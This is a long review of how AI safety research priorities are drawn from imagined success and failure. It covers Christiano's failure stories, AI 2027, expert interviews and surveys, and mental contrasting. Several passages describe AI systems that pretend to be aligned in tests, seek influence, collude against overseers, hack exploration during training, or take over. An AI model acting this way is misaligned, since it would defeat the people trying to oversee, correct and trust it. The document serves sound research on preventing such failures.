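Few people go back to check a plan built around success. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, is an exception. Its author set out the plan for "victory" as the author had understood it in mid-2024:

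1. Buy time. Companies would promise to stop if tests revealed dangerous capabilities. A less attractive alternative was for one company to get many months ahead and spend its lead on safety.
2. Build AI systems that could double or triple research productivity, and keep them aligned or under control with methods that didn't have to work on anything much stronger.
3. Turn the AI systems' work into technical and political solutions.

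The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that governments and companies might accept a pause once the danger was obvious. It also assumed that researchers couldn't solve alignment without AI, but could specify the problems well enough for AI to work on them.

The first step went badly. The author, who helped write the post proposing the companies' commitments, now thinks voluntary promises by single companies are unlikely to hold. Most other companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, many of which don't mention withdrawing a model from use, and Anthropic later relaxed its own. Time also ran short, and by early 2026 the author could no longer rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The current American administration openly opposes "AI safety" and has made international cooperation less likely.

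In 2024 many researchers hoped to understand in detail how neural networks compute their answers, or to prove useful things about their behaviour. The author reports that these ambitious technical programmes also disappointed, and that none had been a major success.

Other parts of the plan held up better. The third part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) reports that practical alignment and control methods kept working at higher levels of capability than some people had expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and the reasoning some of them write out remained fairly honest and useful for monitoring. Anthropic, which many had expected to fall behind, was competing with OpenAI on equal terms despite having less computing power.

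The plan's modest technical assumptions thus held up better than its assumptions about how companies and governments would behave. The evidence for this is weak, because it is one person's quickly written judgement of a plan that a reader said belonged to one part of the field. Working back from success had identified the third step, but the author thought it had received the least effort, with many people hoping to improvise. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI systems will soon be able to do the research this step depends on, and people will have to decide what to ask them and how to check their answers.

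## Alignment priorities drawn from imagined failure

A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on a technique needs to know what could make it fail, and imagining failure is a direct way to find out. Convergence Analysis thinks success stories may be more useful than failure stories for choosing a strategy, but researchers seldom choose a whole strategy. People in the field have imagined failure to describe how a catastrophe might happen, to look for flaws in particular methods, and to ask whether the field itself is making a mistake.

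### Slow and sudden disasters

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), who led alignment research at OpenAI, told a two-part story of AI catastrophe. He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

In the first part, AI systems become extremely good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but much worse at goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Companies, police forces and governments use them to improve their figures. At first people notice when a figure no longer reflects what they care about, and they correct it. As the world grows more complicated, these corrections become too hard for people, who hand them over to AI as well. Eventually police forces keep complaints down by hiding information and intimidating citizens. Many people sense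 that something has gone wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees. Any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well. Favouring systems that seem honest doesn't remove the influence-seeking ones, because seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. These systems stay useful and apparently harmless until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a cyberattack then sets off a series of failures that people can't reverse.

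The first part makes it urgent to supervise AI on tasks whose results people can't easily measure. The second makes it urgent to learn about a system's goals from something other than its behaviour. It also gives governments a reason to limit their dependence on automated systems, although Christiano expects this to be expensive. Someone who imagined only a sudden attack would have much less reason to worry about measurement problems, such as misleading crime statistics.

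In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed something like the first part of Christiano's story under the name "gradual disempowerment". They argued that people could lose control even if no AI ever schemed against them, because economies and governments serve people partly out of need for their work and participation, and AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how much influence people still have, which tests of individual models can't measure.

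In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in the same year, the United States and China keep racing. Researchers at the leading company find signs that its best system is working against them, but the company keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The system designs a successor that serves its own goals, and a few years later the AIs kill almost everyone. Better tests might not change this ending, because the researchers had already found warning signs. A group that started from this story would work out in advance which test results should require a company to stop, and who could enforce that. In November 2026 the project brought its forecasts forward, which leaves little time to agree on such rules.

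### What one vivid story leaves out

A reader of Christiano's post thought that AI could cause disaster in too many ways for one story to cover most of the risk. The reader's examples included AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane, and separate groups that each build a "utopia" that turns out to be terrible. Christiano replied that some of these were different problems, and that he had tried to describe only what happens if developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people want. The reader still worried that one vivid story could stick in people's minds until they thought it was the main risk, or the only one.

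Another reader complained that a journalist at the news site Vox, in retelling the story, took "influence-seeking" to mean skill at persuading people. The reader took it to mean that training favours any system that expands its power, including one that could take control with robot armies. Someone relying on the Vox version might study manipulation, while someone who shared the reader's interpretation would study what training rewards.

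Christiano warned in the post that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. That is a good reason to base priorities on what many stories have in common rather than on the details of one. This approach could still miss an undramatic danger, which may not appear in any of the stories.

Preventing one failure can also make another more likely. Christiano pointed out that governments may not respond until an AI failure is serious enough to alarm them, but if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. This makes it more valuable to record and publish near misses, which could supply some of the same evidence without the damage.

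### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a podcast interview from the following week. Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said he was speaking as a private citizen.

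His picture of failure has changed less than his timetable. In 2019 he wrote that faster progress would leave the basic problems the same but move them inside an AI laboratory. In the lectures he again described people who can't agree on what is happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit their conflicts. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely dangers came from a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

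In the 2026 interview, Christiano put much more weight on theft, which the 2019 story doesn't mention. If a company slows down because its models are going wrong, a rival that has already stolen the models or the training methods can race ahead, and the slowdown achieves little. Christiano therefore thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he expects to take months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share this view. Constantin also reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

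Better security protects the option of slowing down, even though it doesn't make any model safer. Most other safety work depends on having time. Stories about scheming machines can distract from undramatic problems like security.

Christiano is also pessimistic about the technical work. In the introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that better grading and fixes for models that cheat on their tasks should help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves, which many success stories also depend on.

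### Looking for any story in which a method fails

Researchers can also apply imagined failure to one method instead of the whole future. For years, Christiano has examined proposed training methods by looking for any plausible story in which they produce a dangerously misaligned system. If he finds one, he changes the method or drops it. The story doesn't have to be likely, because one coherent exception refutes the claim that a method works whatever the AI turns out to be like, just as one counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture. Researchers can reject many methods this way without building anything, which helps when the systems don't exist yet.

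The second part of the 2019 story is a counterexample to the plan of running thousands of tests and releasing only a system that behaves well in all of them. An influence-seeking system would behave well in every test it recognised. More tests of the same type wouldn't help, so researchers have to look for evidence that the system can't fake. Exploration hacking, in which an agent avoids good arguments during training, is a similar counterexample to debate.

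Searching for stories of failure doesn't show how likely any of them is, so it helps find flaws in methods but is a poor way to rank them. Researchers using it would reject a method that would work in 70 per cent of futures along with a useless one. If they had decades, they could keep looking for something better, but if they have a year or two, a method with a known flaw may be the best they can get.

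In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) criticise the related habit of tracing a failure back to a single root cause. Older methods of safety analysis assumed that one cause triggers a chain of events that ends in an accident. In complex systems, accidents often have many causes that reinforce one another, and a single chain leaves most of them out. They therefore think it is a mistake to require researchers to link their work directly to a particular failure, since this excludes work with indirect effects. Their examples of indirect causes include a company's attitude to safety, the cost of safety features and pressure from competitors.

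They use a simple formula from risk analysis instead:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. At a chemical plant, engineers can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika associate alignment with reducing the hazard, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness (the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations) with reducing vulnerability. A fourth area, which includes improving institutions, affects all three factors.

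Their example is anomaly detection, software that flags unusual behaviour. Few people would give it a central part in a failure story, because it doesn't repair any particular fault. But it can reveal faults nobody has imagined, and a better detector gives fewer false alarms, so operators are less likely to start ignoring it. A group that ranked research only by how often it would have prevented an imagined disaster might undervalue anomaly detection.

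The drawback of this more generous approach is that people can claim an indirect safety benefit for almost any project. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise part of this problem when they warn that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire by making AI more capable.

### Methods that fail for the same reason

AI developers increasingly accept that no single method will make their systems safe. They rely on defence in depth, using several imperfect protections so that one can catch what another misses. This works badly if the protections all fail in the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much these conditions overlap, but only for methods that shape how developers train or design a system, leaving out others such as monitoring and safety testing.

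They began with seven conditions that could defeat many different methods:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay for the method, for example because it makes their AI less capable.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, the AI starts pretending to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
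- Emergent misalignment: further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the AI misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging: checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: the AI behaves well in training but draws the wrong lessons for new situations.

They then asked which conditions would give each of seven methods a real chance of failing. For training on human feedback, capability is a problem because raters who know far less than the AI can't tell whether its statements are true and may reward false ones. Deception is a problem because an AI that pretends to be aligned can also please the raters. Collusion is not a problem because the ratings come directly from people.

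The table shows the results that Dung and Mai give in their summary.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | The same six as AI feedback |
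| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation, possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty, and adjust it | Deception, generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | Cost, generalisation |
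| Scientist AI | The AI explains and answers questions but has no goals to pursue | Cost, possibly capability and collusion |

The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models, but five conditions could cause all three to fail, so a company that used them together would have much less protection than one might expect from three methods. The two methods with the fewest problems, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, are expensive.

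An invented example shows how this changes priorities. Suppose three methods each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and that in 2 per cent of futures a shared condition defeats all three. The chance that everything fails is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1 per cent

A fourth method of the same kind would reduce this only to about 2.0 per cent. A fourth method that fails half the time, but independently of the other three and of the shared condition, would reduce it to about 1.0 per cent. A much less reliable method can therefore be worth far more research than a better one that duplicates existing protection.

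Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to develop Scientist AI, because companies fear falling behind if they accept its drawbacks. They recommend much more research on combining debate with standard training, since debate and representation engineering share almost no weaknesses other than generalisation. Generalisation also deserves attention in its own right, because it threatens every method in the table except Scientist AI.

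By the same reasoning, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weakness. Dung and Mai don't discuss this pair, and nobody knows how well Scientist AI would combine with methods designed for ordinary models.

The entries come from argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Their text is also more pessimistic in places than their summary. In it, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they count capability as a definite problem for Scientist AI.

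The recommendation to combine debate with representation engineering depends heavily on Dung and Mai's view that debate can withstand deception. They base this view on other researchers' proofs that honest strategies succeed in idealised debates. However, Buhl and colleagues could not rule out exploration hacking, and if it can happen, deception could defeat both methods. Dung and Mai also warn that training on representation engineering might teach an AI to deceive more effectively, so protecting against one failure could worsen another.

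Counting conditions treats them as equally likely and, like a fault tree, leaves out any that nobody thought of. The approach is still more useful than a single disaster story, because it makes researchers consider a new method alongside the ones developers already use.

### Supposing that the safety effort has failed

Some people in the effective altruism movement have held informal pre-mortems on their own work. In one online discussion, someone imagined that a new AI had killed everyone in 2026, although safety work had grown steadily until then, and asked what people had done wrong. The questioner answered that they had spent only about a tenth of their time on AI safety and perhaps should have protested more in public. Both answers are about doing too little, and the questioner did not raise the possibility that the work itself did harm.

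Another discussion started from the premise that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, had failed. One participant gave a 10 per cent chance that longtermism was wrong. Other suggested causes included choosing poor ways to influence the future and letting the movement's values drift as it grew. A reader noticed that the participant's probabilities added up to only 65 per cent and asked whether they assumed failure, which they did not. The participant had forecast a failure instead of explaining one, which the leader's announcement in Klein's pre-mortem is meant to prevent.

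A third proposal was a pre-mortem on alignment work that increases the danger from AI. Nobody would sell a house-cleaning robot that broke things, so solving that alignment problem also creates a product, and the profits can pay for more capable AI. The proposer wanted to interview staff confidentially and publish a few simple facts about each project, such as whether it had a process for preventing accidental harm, whether an outsider had checked that process, and whether the process had ever stopped any work. Because the proposer belonged to the field and expected to be too gentle with it, they wanted relative outsiders to check the results.

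### A real retrospective

Richard Ngo, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, began publishing a history of the field in 2026. The first post, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and mostly did the opposite. This argument is much closer to the proposed pre-mortem on harmful work than to the discussions in which people blamed a lack of effort.

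The second post, *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, gives examples from three companies. At OpenAI, researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code and drew many billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving helped start work on the company's first large language model, and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

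Ngo thinks researchers could justify nearly any of this work by its effect "on the margin", arguing that someone else would do it anyway or that using up easy progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later. But the people expected to do it anyway were often alignment researchers at another company, making the same argument. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope", meaning that they treat an outcome as inevitable and so help bring it about.

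Neither part of Christiano's 2019 story includes safety researchers speeding up the technology. A group could add that possibility by asking, for each project, what would happen if everyone who accepted its justification acted on it. Ngo similarly recommends choosing as if on behalf of a much wider range of people than oneself. He also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can hold them to account when those beliefs prove false.

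Ngo also blames how funders judged research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million, although MIRI had warned about advanced AI much earlier. Ngo attributes the difference largely to prestige. A pre-mortem limited to technical methods would also miss this cause.

### Disputes about what went wrong

Readers disagreed with Ngo about whether these choices were mistakes. One asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been if nobody had worked on alignment in public. Another suggested that capabilities were easier to advance, and that any warning about powerful AI was bound to encourage some people to build it. If so, a different strategy might not have produced a better result. A third pointed out that a leading company now takes the danger of AI takeover seriously, and asked whether the world would be better without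 it.

They also disputed individual causes. Christiano, who worked on training with human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that this method made little difference to ChatGPT's success. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes thought the comparison was probably unreliable, because the smaller model had been trained to please the raters who compared the answers. These researchers disagreed about causes even though they had real models and published results to examine, and a group explaining an imagined disaster has much less evidence.

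Pre-mortem experiments suggest that people blame imagined failures on circumstances. Participants in the online discussions showed a different bias. They blamed themselves, but for doing too little of the work they already believed in. Ngo's self-criticism is more serious. He once voted down a post that criticised the field's relations with AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

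Ngo's proposed remedy still favours the research he does now. He works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, and thinks it is the only part of alignment that is reliably good to promote. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and says he dismissed the field during his first five years in AI safety. An early contributor to agent foundations replied that it had little connection with aligning the AI systems people are building now. Another reader thought Ngo was too kind to MIRI, where much of this research began. The reader argued that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money in 2016 would have supported that plan. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan began with theory, so it could fail without doing much harm.

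Retrospectives also tend to overlook people who held back. One researcher described a group that, in early 2023, discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them work through a problem before answering. Its members decided not to publish these ideas and worked on the theory of agents instead. The group later had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and it received almost no credit for its restraint.

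## What experts name when asked about success, failure or neither

Different people wrote the success stories and the failure stories, so the research problems in them may differ because the writers differed, not because the imagined outcomes did. Asking the same people about both outcomes partly avoids this problem. McLean (2024) took this approach in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewing 17 people in the field for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean looked for senior people with varied backgrounds and opinions, but nobody from MIRI, which many interviewees criticised, was available.

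### The same 17 people on disaster, rescue and mistakes

The table gives the most common answers to four of McLean's questions. Mechanistic interpretability means working out how a neural network computes its answers. Black-box evaluations test a model only by its behaviour. Each number is how many people raised a point, so others may have agreed without mentioning it.

| Question | Answers and number of interviewees |
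|---|---|
| How would AI most likely cause an existential catastrophe? | Takeover by misaligned AI (7, with 2 disagreeing); careless AI companies (4); something too complicated for one story (4) |
| What had the AI safety community done in a world where it prevented one? | Found technical solutions (8); got AI regulated (7, with 2 unenthusiastic); spread a safety mindset among developers (6); improved understanding of the problem (4); slowed development (3, with 1 against) |
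| Which research or other activity would reduce the risk most? | Mechanistic interpretability (6, with 2 against); black-box evaluations (4); governance research (4); ways to control AI other than changing its goals (2) |
| What mistakes has the community made? | Relying too much on theoretical arguments (9); being insular (8); communicating badly (6); helping to create the leading AI companies (5); deferring to a few leaders (4); neglecting the public and governments (3) |

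McLean's question about catastrophe was closer to an ordinary critique than to a pre-mortem. McLean asked how AI could cause a catastrophe, without declaring that it had, and often had to push people to say anything concrete. For the question about success, McLean treated the outcome as settled, describing a world in which the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and asked what "we" did. The two questions therefore differ in certainty as well as in whether the outcome is good, and certainty alone may lead people to give more reasons.

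The success question improves on an ordinary success story by leaving out problems that researchers solve in nearly every future, such as teaching models to follow ordinary instructions in the earlier invented example, because solving them isn't what prevented the catastrophe. But it also excludes successes that came from luck or from people outside the community, and it encourages interviewees to credit their own side.

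Of the eight who named technical solutions, five meant thorough safety tests and four meant ways of supervising AI on work that people struggle to check. Those who named regulation mostly wanted governments to require tests before a company releases a model. Holly Elmore also wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down the data centres running a rogue AI. Using those powers successfully would depend on solving a technical problem that another interviewee, Ben Cottier, raised. Switching off an AI quickly is hard because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and other faults.

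People who feared something other than a takeover wanted different research. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and the chance that AI would lock in extreme inequality at about 5 per cent. Belrose wanted more open-source AI so that elites couldn't keep the benefits to themselves. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems working in banking and law would break social and legal rules until people stopped trusting those institutions, as savers do in a bank run. Hadfield was therefore testing whether AI agents can learn to work out a society's rules from what they observe.

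Experts who agreed on the danger still disagreed about which research to do. Evan Hubinger argued that only interpretability can robustly rule out a deceptive model, because nobody knows how changes to training affect the chance of producing one. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations could provide up to 85 per cent of what developers need, and doubted there was time for the breakthroughs that interpretability requires. Interpretability looks better than evaluations to someone imagining a model that passes every test, but worse to someone with a deadline in mind.

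Interpretability also did better when McLean asked directly about research. It got the most votes, but in the answers about success it was only one of several kinds of test that five people had in mind. Seven people named regulation in their answers about success, but only four wanted governance research when asked directly. With 17 interviewees, a difference of three could easily be chance, and people may not think of regulation when asked about research.

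When asked about the field's mistakes, the experts named problems that they did not raise when imagining success or failure. Only three said the field had neglected governments and the public, although seven relied on regulation when they imagined success. Eight thought the field was too insular, and two of them said it had dismissed AI ethics researchers, who work on harms such as discrimination and often want the same audits and tests as alignment researchers.

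Independent evidence supports that complaint. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, well above what chance would produce. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two groups. The analysis leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears.

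McLean calls the results a qualitative interpretation and acknowledges that framing effects were probably present and uncontrolled. Everyone answered the question about catastrophe before the one about success, so ideas could carry over, and the wording changed as the interviews went on. All 17 also took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so their answers can't show what the wider profession would name. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly because they thought a few powerful voices dominated the public debate.

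### Rating research without imagining an outcome

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts to rate research areas without imagining any future. They listed 105 technical areas and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated areas they knew, from 1 to 5, by how strongly they agreed with two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
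- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
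| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 31 | Protecting trained models from theft | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
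| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training proceeds | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The statements nearly cover the two things a ranking needs, which are how much solving a problem would change the outcome and how much extra effort would help solve it. But a rating of 5 for importance means the expert strongly agrees that the effect would be significant, not that it would be large. Most areas were also rated by few people. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, its score would have been 18.4, putting it sixth.

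The survey is weakest on neglected problems. Experts chose to rate areas they knew, so areas that few of them worked on got few ratings. O'Brien and colleagues had to exclude 29 such areas, including tests of how well AI can automate AI research and ways to stop AI from concentrating power. Twenty of the 29 belonged to fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured may explain many of the exclusions. Other experts may be working hard on those problems.

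Judging tractability by what $10 million could achieve also pushed security down the ranking. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for such work, which is a long time if powerful systems arrive in 2027.

Research on which solutions training favours ranked low, which is surprising given Hubinger's argument. If nobody knows how changes to training affect the chance of a deceptive model, this research could matter a great deal. There were only three raters, and they may have had in mind the existing theory, which mostly concerns simpler questions. Still, imagining that training produces a deceptive system gives researchers a reason to study this topic that they might not think of when rating it on its own.

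Among these experts, applying and validating interpretability methods came 13th, while analysing a network's individual features and circuits came 60th and produced the second-largest disagreement in the survey. How popular interpretability looks therefore depends partly on which kind people have in mind.

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements. Yet alignment researchers don't think the field is on track to solve alignment, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Both can be true, because someone rating areas one at a time doesn't have to consider whether they add up to a solution, as someone writing a success story does. AE Studio also found that alignment researchers were good at predicting how their colleagues would rank research directions. Surveys may therefore mostly collect a ranking that researchers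 already know, which is a reason to try questions that might change it.

### Lists from a conference and a company

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries commented on a draft based on existing research agendas. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, but doesn't rank the topics.

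The 2026 edition followed a second meeting, with participants from 13 countries. Its main change was to add a fourth part to the agenda on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. In 2025, resilience had been a subsection of the part on control. The new edition also gave separate sections to models that anyone can download, to AI agents and to interactions among them. It put more emphasis on checking the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI, and on measuring how far companies have automated their own research.

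The writers attributed most of these changes to events of the previous year. For example, misuse had grown, and developers were using AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. A list that changes in response to events will change too late for an unprecedented disaster. Christiano had already made a case for resilience in his 2019 failure story.

Anthropic's Alignment Science team made its list of recommended directions by asking members to describe problems they thought important. The team calls the result a "tasting menu" and says it isn't comprehensive. Topics include measuring how aligned a model is, monitoring AI with other AI, and supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. The team names several problems that few people have explored:

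- whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer;
- how to detect automatically when a strong model does something that a weaker model would find surprising;
- defences that learn from an attacker's earlier attempts.

These lists include some imagined outcomes. Anthropic says its research matters in futures with a substantial risk of catastrophe, which is a mild form of planning for the futures where effort makes a difference. Its section on groups of AI agents reads like a short pre-mortem, in which one agent reports a critical problem to a second, which reports it to a third, and no human ever hears of it. O'Brien and colleagues also define importance in a way that directs experts towards severe harm.

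The lists share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues based theirs largely on a 2024 review of open problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues. The *Singapore Consensus* drew on the same review and on Anthropic's recommendations.

### Which problems each framing brings up

The table below compares eleven problems. The success and failure columns draw on McLean's interviews and on published stories, and the last column covers the expert survey, both editions of the Singapore document and Anthropic's recommendations.

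| Problem | Success | Failure | Lists with no imagined outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, near the top of the survey |
| Detecting models that behave well only in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, near the top of the survey |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes, but 31st in the survey |
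| Verifying that countries keep an AI agreement | Yes | Only the race it would prevent | Yes, but 49th in the survey |
| Moving control of an AI from a company to a public institution | Implied, where an interim arrangement has to end | No | No |
| Explaining AI research to the people who must approve it | Yes | As a danger, not a research problem | Only the related problem of checking answers |
| Measuring how much influence people still have | No | Yes | Only in 2026, as part of gradual disempowerment |
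| Preventing extreme concentration of wealth or power | One interviewee | Yes | In the survey, but excluded for too few ratings |
| Avoiding safety work that speeds up dangerous AI | No | Yes, in a real retrospective | As a warning, not a research area |
| Stopping hidden instructions from hijacking AI agents | No | No | Yes |

The first three problems appear in both the stories and the survey, so a group can find them without imagining success or failure. Protecting models from theft appears in both too, but the case for it is stronger in the stories. There, a slowdown fails without security, whereas an expert asked what $10 million would achieve in two years sees security as an expensive engineering job.

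When experts imagine success, they are more likely to name two problems that arise after alignment has gone fairly well: transferring control and explaining research. When they imagine failure, they are more likely to name slow damage, such as people's declining influence, and harm done by the safety field itself. Neither kind of story includes the hijacking of AI agents, probably because it already happens and looks minor beside extinction or a good future. It also isn't as neglected as the other problems, since companies can't sell agents that strangers can hijack.

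The best candidates for neglected problems are therefore transferring control, measuring human influence, preventing concentration of power, and avoiding safety work that backfires. The evidence that they get little work is indirect, because nobody in these sources counted the people working on them. They were missing from research lists, had too few raters, or were added to the lists late. O'Brien and colleagues and the Singapore writers also deliberately left out policy research, so their lists would omit a mainly political problem even if many people were working on it.

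### Differences between authors

Different people wrote the documents compared here, for different readers and in different years, and any of these differences could produce what looks like an effect of framing. The problem of explaining research to the people in charge appears mainly in one essay, and its author might have raised it in a failure story too. Belrose and Hadfield would probably have named inequality and trust whatever McLean had asked.

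The table also depends on how finely it divides the problems. If explaining research to the people who approve it counted as part of supervising work they can't check, it would move from a row that experts mentioned mostly when asked about success to one they mentioned whether asked about success, failure or neither.

None of these surveys or interviews randomly assigned researchers to imagine success or failure. Keysor's and Gandhi's teams compared the two framings directly in experiments, but their participants weren't choosing research priorities.

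A fair test would give similar researchers the same briefing, tell a random half that alignment had succeeded and the rest that it had failed, and ask everyone to list the research that mattered most. Judges who didn't know which group had written each list would then sort the answers. If 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other would name a given problem, the test would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many people in total as answered O'Brien and colleagues, and at their response rate it would mean inviting about 1,200 researchers.

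## Using both framings in one exercise

McLean's interviewees imagined a catastrophe and then a rescue, but McLean did not ask them to combine the two. Psychologists, management researchers and water planners have each tried to combine a hoped-for future with what could prevent it, though mostly for goals that are much easier to picture than safe superintelligence.

### Mental contrasting

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed a technique called mental contrasting. A person names a wish that matters to them and seems feasible, imagines the best outcome of fulfilling it, then identifies and imagines the main obstacle within themselves. *Promoting the Self-Regulation of Stress in Health Care Providers* gives the example of a health worker who wants to stay calm when patients blame her. She pictures herself responding in a comforting way, then pictures her urge to tell the patient off.

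*Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* explains why this should work. Imagining the obstacle right after the good outcome shows people that they have to act now to get what they want. If they expect to overcome the obstacle, they work harder, and if they don't, they let the wish go and spend their effort elsewhere. Oettingen calls thinking only about the good future "indulging", which hides the need to act, and thinking only about obstacles "dwelling", which gives people no direction.

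Indulging may even reduce effort. In research Oettingen and Doris Mayer published in 2002, two years later, graduates who had often had positive fantasies about finding a job had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. Graduates who expected to find a job did better. This is a correlation, and people who disliked applying may have daydreamed more. Still, a research group that only imagines success could enjoy the fantasy without starting the work.

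Many trials combine mental contrasting with if-then plans, such as "if a patient shouts at me, I will take a slow breath". *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 21 studies of this combination, with 15,907 participants. The combination improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.336 standard deviations, so the average person who used it did better than about 63 per cent of those who did not. The effect was larger when participants dealt with an experimenter (0.465) than when they worked from documents (0.277). Wang and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The benefit of the contrast also can't be separated from that of the if-then plans in these figures.

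*Spontaneous Goal-Related Cognition Predicts Well-Being and Real-World Goal Attainment Across Adulthood* looked for mental contrasting in people's ordinary thoughts by asking them to think aloud. The overall frequency of contrasting did not predict progress towards their goals. People made more progress when contrasting made up a larger share of their thoughts about goals, but this result comes from a follow-up analysis.

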